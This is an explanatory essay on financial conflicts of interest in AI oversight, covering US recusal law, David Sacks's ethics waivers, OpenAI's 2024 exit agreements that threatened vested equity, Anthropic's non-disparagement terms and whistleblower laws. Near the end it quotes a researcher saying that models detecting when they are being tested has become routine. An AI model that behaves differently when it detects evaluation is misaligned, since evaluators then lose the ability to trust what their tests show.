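Section 208 of Title 18, the US federal criminal code, bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know that it affects their own financial interests, whatever their intentions. It applies to most officers and employees of the executive branch, including part-time advisers, but not to the president, the vice-president or members of Congress. A deliberate violation can bring up to five years in prison.

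An official is treated as sharing the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, and any organisation the official works for or is negotiating with about a job. An official in Cuéllar's position would have had to stop working on matters affecting Anthropic as soon as they began discussing a job there. Anthropic could apply the same rule to its trustees and publish the date each negotiation began.

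"Particular matter" covers a contract, an investigation, or a rule aimed at a specific industry, such as export controls on AI chips. It does not cover very broad policy, such as a change to income tax. Regulations allow an official to own up to $15,000 of a listed company's stock and still work on a case in which the company is a party, or up to $25,000 and still work on a rule for its industry. The $10 million holding in the earlier examples is 400 times the higher limit.

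Under conflict-of-interest law for government officials, taking part in a decision includes giving advice or making a recommendation, as well as approving it. By that standard, Altman recused himself from the Helion deal too late, because he had already recommended the company. He was not a government official, however, and did not break that law.

An official with a disqualifying holding can recuse themselves, sell it or ask for a waiver. Recusal works when the matter is a small part of the job. Selling removes the conflict altogether. If the Office of Government Ethics issues a certificate of divestiture before the sale, the official can postpone capital gains tax by putting the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. Without the certificate, someone selling $10 million of shares that cost almost nothing would owe $3 million at the illustrative 30% rate. An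 AI company employee who sells shares to judge a model more fairly cannot postpone the tax this way.

A waiver lets the official keep the holding and still work on the matter. After full disclosure, the person who appointed the official must decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Regulations allow that person to compare the holding with the official's total wealth. The reasoning is the same as for the founders' logarithmic rule, and it favours the rich. A $10 million stake would disqualify an official who owned little else, but might be judged insignificant for one with a fortune of $1 billion.

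### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while still working at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He could do both because he was a special government employee, a category for temporary advisers who serve up to 130 days a year. Such employees cannot receive certificates of divestiture, so he had to pay any tax on his asset sales in the usual way.

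Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. He also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

The White House then waived the conflicts that remained. The Lever quotes a memo of 5 March 2025 in which David Warrington, the White House counsel, cleared Sacks to work on matters of "general applicability" to the digital asset industry. A second waiver covered AI. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reports that, according to the two waivers, Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his service.

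Critics thought Sacks's remaining holdings were large. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft still held more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous and objective analysis. A spokeswoman for Sacks replied that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. Both sides may be right, since a person can lose millions by selling early and still own hundreds of stakes that gain value when the government favours the industry.

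The number of investments is a poor measure of their value, and many start-ups now describe themselves as AI companies. A list with values would help settle the argument. But lawmakers complained, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, that Sacks's financial disclosure was not public, so outsiders could not check the facts behind the waiver. Senator Warren's office (2025) later asked whether he had stayed beyond the limit for a temporary adviser, the status that allowed him to keep his private job.

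The White House also issued the waivers itself, a month after Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Government Ethics. Thompson's warning that managing a conflict without independent oversight amounts to permitting it seems to apply. A waiver can be reasonable when an official's expertise is rare and their remaining stake is small, but someone who did not choose the official should make that judgment.

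Sacks's policy views alone are not evidence that his holdings influenced his advice, since many people who own no AI shares also oppose AI regulation. Fortune (2026), which was calling him a former czar by May 2026, presented him as the clearest example of the administration's earlier resistance to AI oversight. The administration began to reconsider after he had left, but Fortune attributes this mainly to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

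### Hiring from the companies the government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal institute that tests advanced AI models, has a harder recruitment problem because its best candidates often come from the companies whose models it examines. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. Before Burns finished the hiring process, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes only one reason, a wish to move in a different direction.

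A director with shares in both companies could hardly rely on recusal, because it would rule out most of the job. A waiver would expose every favourable test result to the criticism that Sacks faced. The remaining option is to sell, but in April 2026 both companies were private and controlled who could sell and when. A certificate of divestiture reduces the tax on a sale but does not help the director find a buyer. A candidate might therefore have to forfeit the equity, and few people would give up several million dollars for a government salary in a post that may not last. Mills reported that Fall resigned after three months.

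AI companies could make divestment easier by promising to buy back vested equity, at the latest tender price, from anyone who takes a government job overseeing AI. The promise would have to apply automatically, because executives who could decide case by case would be choosing which former employees could afford to take those jobs.

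## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI could silence even someone whose judgement was sound, because it controlled whether they kept their equity and whether they could sell it.

### The papers a departing employee received

The news site Vox published three versions of OpenAI's exit papers that month. One set, from OpenAI (2024), opens with a letter confirming the employee's resignation and asking for their key card and laptop. The letter also requires anyone with vested units, the rights to future profits that staff then held in place of shares, to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

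In an ordinary release, a departing employee gives up the right to sue over past events at work, often in return for severance pay. OpenAI's release covered a long list of claims, including retaliation and whistleblowing claims. In return, the employee got nothing beyond the units they had already earned.

The release also restricted what the employee could say afterwards:

- The employee could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI, its officers, its staff or its investors in a way calculated to harm its reputation. The ban had no end date and no exception for true statements.
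- The employee had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser and close family, but if a spouse then told a friend, the employee was in breach.
- If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.
- Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco.

The letter allowed 60 days, but the release lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven. Vox reported that one person asked for another week to review the papers, and an OpenAI representative insisted on the seven-day limit. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

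After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning that it could cancel his units and instead warned that he could not sell them. It wrote in the new documents that people who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Tender offers were almost the only way to sell OpenAI equity, so he could have owned units worth millions on paper without ever receiving money for them.

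The secrecy clause helped keep the other terms in place because departing staff could not warn their colleagues, and people considering a job at OpenAI could not find out what they would have to sign when they left. Jason Kwon, who signed the letter as general counsel, later told staff that the provision threatening equity had existed since 2019, which means outsiders did not learn of it for about five years.

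### The powers in OpenAI's equity agreement

The exit papers relied on a longer contract, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Staff held their units through Aestas, and Altman signed the agreement on OpenAI's behalf.

Under this contract, OpenAI would cancel all the units of anyone who left and did not sign a release within 60 days. The cancellation took effect from the day they left, so they also had to return any payments received on the units since then. OpenAI could also remove a holder if it decided in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and reduce their units to zero. An employee who publicly accused the company of recklessness could plausibly have met that description.

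Two further clauses gave OpenAI control over units it had not cancelled. It could buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "Fair Market Value", and it could decide who took part in a tender offer, how many units they sold and at what price.

CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that the buy-back clause alarmed former staff. They asked whether OpenAI could buy back their units for nothing, because they had to tell the tax authorities that the fair market value was $0 whenever they received units. That seems unlikely. New claims on future profits commonly count as worthless for tax because they would pay nothing if the company closed that day, and by 2024 investors were paying a great deal for the same units. OpenAI said that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

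The contract described the required release as covering legal claims up to the day the employee left, and did not mention criticism. Even someone who read it carefully before joining would have learned of the lifelong ban on criticism only when leaving, having expected to give up only those claims.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. In a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he said that he had hoped OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but that it never did. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

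He understood from the exit papers and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak was more important. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

TIME put Kokotajlo's equity at about $2 million. He wrote in an online discussion that it was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family would have had at most about $350,000 without it.

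He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He asked others in the discussion whether the sacrifice was worth it, assuming he would otherwise have used the money to do good. One person replied that nobody who had signed such an agreement with a major AI developer should lead work on AI safety or policy, so refusing had kept those careers open to him. His question shows how planning to give money away can also encourage silence, since a donor with $2 million to give could tell themselves that signing would help more people than speaking would.

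Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity in the end. OpenAI promised in May not to cancel anyone's vested units, including those of people who had not signed. According to Mowshowitz, Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented Kokotajlo without charge, also referred to Kokotajlo's equity being restored. Kokotajlo could not have known when he refused to sign that this would happen.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher who left OpenAI that spring, also refused to sign its exit papers. By his own account, OpenAI fired him shortly before equity worth close to $1 million was due to vest, and offered to let him have it if he signed. Because his equity had not vested, OpenAI was offering him something new for his signature, whereas Kokotajlo stood to lose pay he had already earned.

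### The apology and the signatures

On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the ban on criticism and the threat to equity. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, had just resigned, and outsiders were wondering why so few former employees would talk. After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy, but when asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

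Altman apologised in a public post the next day. According to Vox, he wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that the exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling it. He added that he was embarrassed and "did not know this was happening".

Piper's second report, on 22 May, made that harder to believe. It showed Kwon's signature on the letter with the 60-day condition, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap's on the release, and Altman's on the 2023 agreement. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into that agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

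Altman's signature shows that he approved the power to cancel equity about a year before he denied knowing of it. It does not prove that he knew about the clause, because chief executives sign many long contracts that they have not read closely. In an April 2025 court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices, apparently meaning the exit agreements. Markov had first-hand knowledge of what Altman had told staff, but he made the declaration in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI while working for Anthropic, so he also had a competitor's reasons to be critical.

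Altman held no units. Declining equity reduced his own financial interest in OpenAI, but it did not stop the company he ran from using other people's equity to keep them quiet.

### How OpenAI released its former staff

On 22 May, OpenAI also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it. The company made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Piper believed this exception covered Sutskever, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had left OpenAI in 2021.

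OpenAI worded its release emails differently for different people, according to recipients' comments that Mowshowitz collected. It emailed Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, to release him from the ban on criticism. But he still had to keep the agreement itself secret, so he felt unable to tell anyone about the release. He asked OpenAI for permission, and it agreed. William Saunders, who left later, quoted an email in which OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement.

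A company can change its intentions, and the release allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. Still, OpenAI would struggle to sue someone who spoke out after receiving such an email, because courts are reluctant to let a company go back on an assurance that people have relied on. Piper followed up with about six former employees she had interviewed before the change, and all said OpenAI had released them.

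### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to share that information. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable, but confidentiality agreements prevent staff from doing so. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws offer little help because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

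The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They should provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They should let staff discuss risks openly, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

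Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, TIME reported. The four current employees all signed anonymously, two weeks after OpenAI had promised to stop threatening equity. They could still lose their jobs, and OpenAI still controlled when they could sell their equity.

The fourth principle drew the most criticism. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in a public reply to the signatories that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He thought product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying colleagues had asked for her ethical concerns before launches even though they knew she might delay a launch. Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. Achiam's objection does not apply to the first principle, because people can criticise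 a company without revealing its secrets.

### Who could sell, and when

In May, OpenAI promised not to cancel units, but the promise did not cover the right to sell them. CNBC reported on 11 June that in at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of units each, while former employees could sell only $2 million and usually had to wait months longer. Former employees who had joined competitors could not take part in the tender offers and had to sell through separate deals with OpenAI or buyers it approved.

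OpenAI hoped to hold one tender offer a year. If the price stayed the same, a former employee with $10 million of units would have needed five annual offers to sell what a current employee could sell in one. The limits on sales therefore kept former employees financially tied to OpenAI for longer, including any who left to evaluate AI models or advise a government on regulating them.

OpenAI explained that the law required it to give the same information to everyone in a tender offer, and that earlier offers had disclosed detailed finances and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. This is a good reason to treat people who work for competitors separately, but it does not explain why someone who has left for a university would have a lower limit.

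OpenAI changed the rules later that month. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), it gave current and former staff the same sales limit, let people who worked for competitors take part in sales, and promised not to force anyone to sell at fair market value. Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more units than investors had agreed to buy.

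Goldman said the SoftBank offer that December had looser rules than earlier offers. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning another sale, open to current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years.

The new rules did not mention OpenAI's "donation rounds", in which current employees could give some of their vested units to charity. According to earlier messages, these rounds would probably be open only to active employees. Someone who resigned over safety might therefore have been unable to sell their units quickly or to give them away.

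### The complaint to the securities regulator

On 1 July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, and their letter became public on 13 July. Nicodemus reports in the trade publication Compliance Week that they accused OpenAI of discouraging staff from reporting securities violations to regulators. They also alleged that staff had to give up their right to whistleblower awards and tell the company if they communicated with regulators. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office shared the letter with the agency, as saying that OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers.

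*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, claimed that OpenAI's employment contracts blocked staff from raising concerns with federal regulators. But the exit release that Vox published expressly allowed former employees to give information to any federal agency, though it required them to give up any money that might result if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The complaint also covered other agreements, which may have been stricter.

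The clause about money could be important because an SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations, and the SEC has treated requiring people to give up whistleblower awards as obstruction. In 2023 Monolith Resources, another private company, paid a $225,000 penalty over separation agreements that required staff to give up such awards.

In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the SEC had investigated the company. On the same day, Altman posted that in May OpenAI had voided both the ban on criticism and its right to cancel vested equity, which he said it had never used.

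### What OpenAI threatened and what it did

| Power | Did OpenAI warn people about it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel vested units if the holder did not sign a release | Yes, in the exit letter and in emails | OpenAI says it never did this |
| Take back units after a breach of the release | Yes, in the release | No publicly known case |
| Exclude former staff from tender offers | Yes, in papers sent to at least one person | OpenAI says eligible former staff could always sell at the same price, but they had lower limits and longer waits |
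| Buy back units at fair market value | It was in the 2023 agreement | No publicly known case, and OpenAI promised in June 2024 not to do it |

OpenAI says it never cancelled vested equity, and no one has publicly contradicted this. But its statement is weak evidence that the threat was empty, because most people signed, so the company had no reason to carry it out. Kokotajlo's refusal did not test the threat either. He resigned in April, so his 60 days could not have run out before the end of May, and by then OpenAI had publicly promised not to cancel anyone's units.

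The threat to vested equity took effect when departing employees signed, so it could mislead the public even if OpenAI never cancelled any equity. Suppose 20 researchers leave a company, eight of them with serious safety concerns, and seven of those eight sign agreements not to criticize it. Outsiders hear criticism from only one of the 20 and may conclude that the critic is unusual.

### Whether the terms were enforceable

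OpenAI dropped the terms before any court had ruled on them, and former employees had several arguments against them.

A contract normally requires each side to give something, but in return for giving up the right to criticise OpenAI, the employee only kept units they already owned. OpenAI could reply that the units had always been conditional, because the 2023 agreement required a release. But that agreement described a release of past claims, which is much narrower than a lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI's best answer was probably that the same clause required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

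Employment law gave former staff further arguments. California does not let employers demand a release before paying wages already earned, although it is uncertain whether profit units count as wages. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving up age-discrimination claims, and another seven to change their minds after signing. OpenAI's release covered those claims but had to be signed within seven days. The short deadline would have invalidated only the waiver of age-discrimination claims.

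Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, had signed the release. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, she wrote that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, according to later legal advice. When she signed, she had assumed that it could not possibly cover true and reasonable criticism.

OpenAI had a stronger legal basis for excluding people from tender offers than for cancelling their units, because the 2023 agreement let it choose who took part. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to do so. Other lawyers thought its treatment of people who joined competitors might be open to legal challenge, especially in California, which protects workers' freedom to change jobs. A federal ban on non-compete agreements would have helped these former employees, but a court blocked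 it in August 2024 before it took effect.

Even a clause that would probably fail in court can keep people quiet. The expected cost of speaking is roughly

expected cost of speaking = value of unsold equity × chance of losing it

Someone with $2 million in units who saw a 10% chance that OpenAI could take them or block their sale would face an expected loss of $200,000. They might also have to pay the company's legal fees if they lost the arbitration. They would need good legal advice to learn that the chance was really 2%, and OpenAI wanted an answer within a week.

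This cost does not depend on how much influence the employee has at the company. A junior engineer who criticises the company in public can lose all their units, just as a senior manager can.

### Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements

Anthropic also had agreements that barred some people from criticising it. On 30 June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret.

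Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied a few days later that Anthropic had never tied such an agreement to vested equity. He said the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had come to recognise that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

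McCandlish conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could reveal the agreements' existence. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, replied that his had made it perfectly clear that he could not. Anthropic had since released him from the agreement.

Nanda had also signed the "Right to Warn" letter, and said at the time that he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employers. There is no reason to think he was insincere. But if his agreement with Anthropic was still in force that day, readers did not know to take it into account. A secret agreement makes honest praise less useful to the public, because readers cannot tell whether the person was free to criticize.

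Anthropic's terms put much less pressure on people than OpenAI's did. Someone who turns down $100,000 in severance to speak freely gives up money the company did not already owe them, whereas Kokotajlo, at OpenAI, expected to lose most of what his family owned. But Anthropic's agreements became public only after the OpenAI dispute prompted questions about them, and Anthropic began its review two weeks after Piper's first report. In October 2024, Anthropic added a commitment to its safety policy that any future non-disparagement clause would not be secret or stop people from raising safety concerns.

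### What giving up the equity restores

Forfeiting equity ends this kind of pressure, as does selling it if the company allows a sale. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work, without knowing that the company claimed the power to cancel it. A completed gift should also end the pressure, since the donor no longer owns anything the company could cancel. A pledge leaves the pressure in place because the employee still owns the units.

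Selling equity does not cancel an agreement that the employee has already signed. Barnes had signed the release. She did not recall financial penalties ever affecting her decisions, but she thought that having signed probably had. She wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that AI companies would trust METR with confidential information.

She also thought other pressures discouraged criticism more than the exit agreements did. AI companies can refuse to work with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there, and many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. She named confidentiality agreements as another main pressure, and giving up equity does not affect those.

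Kokotajlo took on no new obligations when he left, but TIME noted that the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. A former manager in his position could tell the public that their old employer releases models too quickly, but could not describe the odd test results that led them to think so. The company could then dismiss the criticism as one person's opinion.

### Whistleblower laws for AI staff

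Legislators have started to protect people who pass on that kind of evidence. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company.

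SB 53 would have helped Kokotajlo only a little. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and a governance researcher may not qualify. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but Kokotajlo wanted to speak to the public. The manager with odd test results would probably qualify, but might struggle to show that the results pointed to a specific and substantial danger.

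In May 2025, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the company had broken no existing rule. Staff could not waive these rights by contract, including in a release like OpenAI's. Someone who lost their job for reporting could get it back with double back pay. But the bill covers only reports made to the government or within the company, so it would not protect a former employee who gave confidential test results to a newspaper.

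European law goes further in that respect. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects both current and former workers, and in some cases it protects people who go public, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. This is close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter, although the directive covers only reports of legal breaches.

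Most of these rules would probably treat cancelling a whistleblower's equity as retaliation. Keeping someone out of a tender offer is harder to challenge, because a private company can usually find another reason for its choice of sellers. Once their lock-up ends, former employees of a listed company can sell on the stock market without their old employer's permission. Anthropic's former staff will soon be able to do this, while OpenAI's still depend on the company to let them sell.

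## What giving up a stake tells outsiders

Outsiders often find people more believable after they give up shares. This may be because a person's judgement improves once they have no shares to protect. It may also be because few people would give up that much money, so doing it reveals a character the person already had.

Some people who follow the industry want AI developers to pay risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. Evaluators might then judge models better, but outsiders would learn nothing about any evaluator's character, because the evaluators would have had no choice. If an evaluator chooses to give away all their shares on the day they retire, outsiders do learn something about their character, though the gift comes too late to improve any of their decisions at the company.

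If giving up shares improves judgement, a developer should require it of everyone who judges risk. But if it mainly reveals character, requiring it would stop outsiders from learning who has that character, because the people who care most about money would have to comply too. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, because the advisers who refused a conflicted payment may have been more honest to begin with.

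### How much a sacrifice reveals

Economists call an action a costly signal if it is informative because some people would not find it worth copying. Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why employers might pay graduates more even if students learned nothing useful. If less able people find a degree harder to get, having one is evidence of ability. Giving up shares could work the same way, because it is a smaller sacrifice for someone who cares more about safety than about money.

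Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after seeing the action = odds before × (chance that a safety-first person does it ÷ chance that a money-first person does it)

Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that an employee puts safety before money. Suppose also that 20% of safety-first employees would make an irrevocable sacrifice, such as forfeiting shares, but only 2% of money-first employees would. Safety-first employees are then 10 times as likely to make the sacrifice, so seeing it raises the probability that the employee puts safety first from 50% to about 91%. If 60% of safety-first employees and 40% of money-first employees would make a revocable pledge, the first group is only 1.5 times as likely to make one, and seeing a pledge raises the probability to just 60%. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The table applies them to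 1,000 people.

| What the person does | Of 500 who put safety first | Of 500 who put money first | Chance that this person puts safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an irrevocable sacrifice | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Makes no irrevocable sacrifice | 400 | 490 | 45% |
| Makes a revocable pledge | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Makes no pledge | 200 | 300 | 40% |

Outsiders learn very little from someone keeping their shares in this example, because most safety-first people keep theirs too. Declining to make even a pledge counts slightly more against a person, since pledges are common and easy to make.

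The answer also depends on the outsider's initial beliefs and on how many money-first people would make the sacrifice. A sceptic who thinks that only 10% of staff put safety first would be 53% confident that a particular employee does after seeing them make an irrevocable sacrifice. If 10% of money-first people would make the sacrifice, instead of 2%, an outsider who started from even odds would be only 67% confident.

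A pledge tells outsiders more once the person is free to carry it out. Suppose 90% of pledgers who put safety first would complete the gift within a year of being allowed to, compared with 30% of other pledgers. If the probability that a pledger puts safety first starts at 60%, completing the gift would raise it to 82%, and failing to complete it in that time would lower it to 18%. Outsiders can apply this test to Anthropic's founders after their lock-up ends, though a founder might delay because choosing charities well is difficult.

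### Other reasons to give shares away

People who put money first sometimes have their own reasons to give up shares, which weakens the signal. A founder who pledges to give away most of a fortune gets admiring press coverage immediately and gives up the money later, if at all. A pledge could also help a company recruit researchers who would hesitate to make its founders richer, and better staff would raise the value of the shares the founders keep.

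Even an irrevocable gift can cost an early Anthropic employee only about a tenth of what the charity receives, after tax relief and Anthropic's match. The sacrifice also depends on the giver's wealth. An Anthropic founder who completed the 80% pledge would still be a billionaire, while Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth.

A sacrifice can also fail as a signal because it puzzles people. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Altman as wondering whether to "just take one share of equity" so that he would never again have to answer questions about having none. Most founders own a large part of their company, so people may look for a hidden motive in one who doesn't. Altman was also already rich, so refusing equity was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for most people.

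### Sincere people can still be wrong

In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their possessions because they sincerely but wrongly believed the world would end that October. Similarly, even if outsiders know there is a 91% chance that a researcher puts safety before money, they can't infer from this whether the researcher has estimated the risk correctly.

People who resign are also unlikely to be representative of their colleagues. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees who all put safety first but estimate the risk differently because the evidence is unclear. If 50 of them estimate it at more than 30%, the next person to resign in protest will probably be one of those 50. The public then hears an estimate that 99% of equally sincere colleagues would consider too high. The colleagues' own estimates may skew low, however, because people who thought the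 risk unacceptable may have left earlier or never applied.

People who forfeit shares on leaving have often lost trust in the company already, as Kokotajlo had at OpenAI. Giving up the shares may deepen that distrust. Someone who has given up millions of dollars because they believe a company is reckless would find it painful to learn that the company had been careful. They may therefore have a reason to exaggerate the danger, even though they no longer have a financial reason to play it down.

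Outsiders can partly avoid this problem by checking a critic's reasons. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future because, he said, companies under pressure to race have to "cut corners". He also said that models detecting when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Other researchers can test that claim without trusting Coxon.

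### Interests that remain without shares

Drake Thomas, who helps train Anthropic's models and owns equity in the company, thinks other pressures affect his judgement far more than his shares do. He named his social environment, his secure and prestigious job, his reluctance to hurt people's feelings or say something wrong, and the attraction of being "in the know". He thought the effect of Anthropic's commercial success on his equity was "a tiny tiny fraction" of the total pressure on his judgement.

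Thomas said he had hardly ever thought about his equity when arguing inside Anthropic for something that would cost it money. Another participant in the discussion objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Gneezy and colleagues' experiment supports this objection, since advisers in it changed their beliefs to suit a commission. But the objection applies equally to friendship and prestige, which Thomas would still have if he gave away all his shares.

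The wish to be first can conflict with caution even more directly than money does. In September 2024, a source told Fortune (2024) that when investors wanted Altman to own part of OpenAI, he said they should not invest if they did not understand the "intrinsic motivation of getting to helpful AGI faster". An executive with that motive loses something from every delay, whether or not they own shares.

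Rivalry can also push staff to hurry even if they don't want to be first for its own sake. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. An employee who honestly believes that a competitor would build the same system less carefully has a moral reason to hurry, and giving away shares doesn't weaken that belief.

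Control is another interest, separate from equity. Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their shares and still keep their controlling vote. Altman has said that power comes closer than money to explaining why he does his job.

Greg Brockman's testimony in the Musk trial shows how money and recognition can become mixed up. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that early in OpenAI's history he asked in his journal, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given the other $29 billion of his stake to the nonprofit. Brockman defended the stake as something he had earned, saying that he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into building the company, and maintained that his finances came second to its mission. If he gave up the stake, he would presumably still want credit for the work, and he would get more credit if OpenAI succeeded.

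Employees who give away their shares also have a salary and career prospects to protect. Suppose an employee earns $360,000 a year at an AI developer and could earn $160,000 at a nonprofit. Losing the job would cost them $700,000 over three and a half years, as much as the employee with $10 million in shares would lose after tax if the price fell 10%. Someone who has made enemies by delaying a release might also find it harder to get another job in the industry.

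Someone who gives up their shares can still have a charitable interest in the company's success. Thomas expects his colleagues to give to much the same causes as he does, and together they hold far more equity. He estimated that without his own shares he would still have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

### The case for keeping shares

One researcher who joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character explained publicly why he planned to accept equity for the time being. He agreed that it could bias his judgement and said he might give it up later. But he wanted money to donate, to help his family, and to give him security and the freedom to change jobs or pay for his own projects.

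Money does make it easier to resign. Someone with $3 million in savings could spend $90,000 (3%) a year while looking for work or criticising a former employer. But shares provide this freedom only after the owner has sold them. Until then they can give the owner a reason to stay, especially if more are about to vest. The argument from independence therefore favours accepting equity and selling it as soon as possible.

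The argument from donations is weaker for employees with more influence over releases. Suppose a senior evaluator's shares would eventually pay for $5 million of safety work, and there is a 1% chance that owning them will lead the evaluator to approve a harmful release they would otherwise have stopped. If the safety work is valued at what it costs, keeping the shares is worthwhile only when the release would do less than $500 million in damage. For an engineer with little influence and the same shares, the chance might be one in a million, which would raise the threshold to $5 trillion. The safety work could be worth several times what it costs, which would raise both thresholds. But a catastrophe could easily do more than $500 million in damage, so the evaluator has much less reason than the engineer to rely on this argument.

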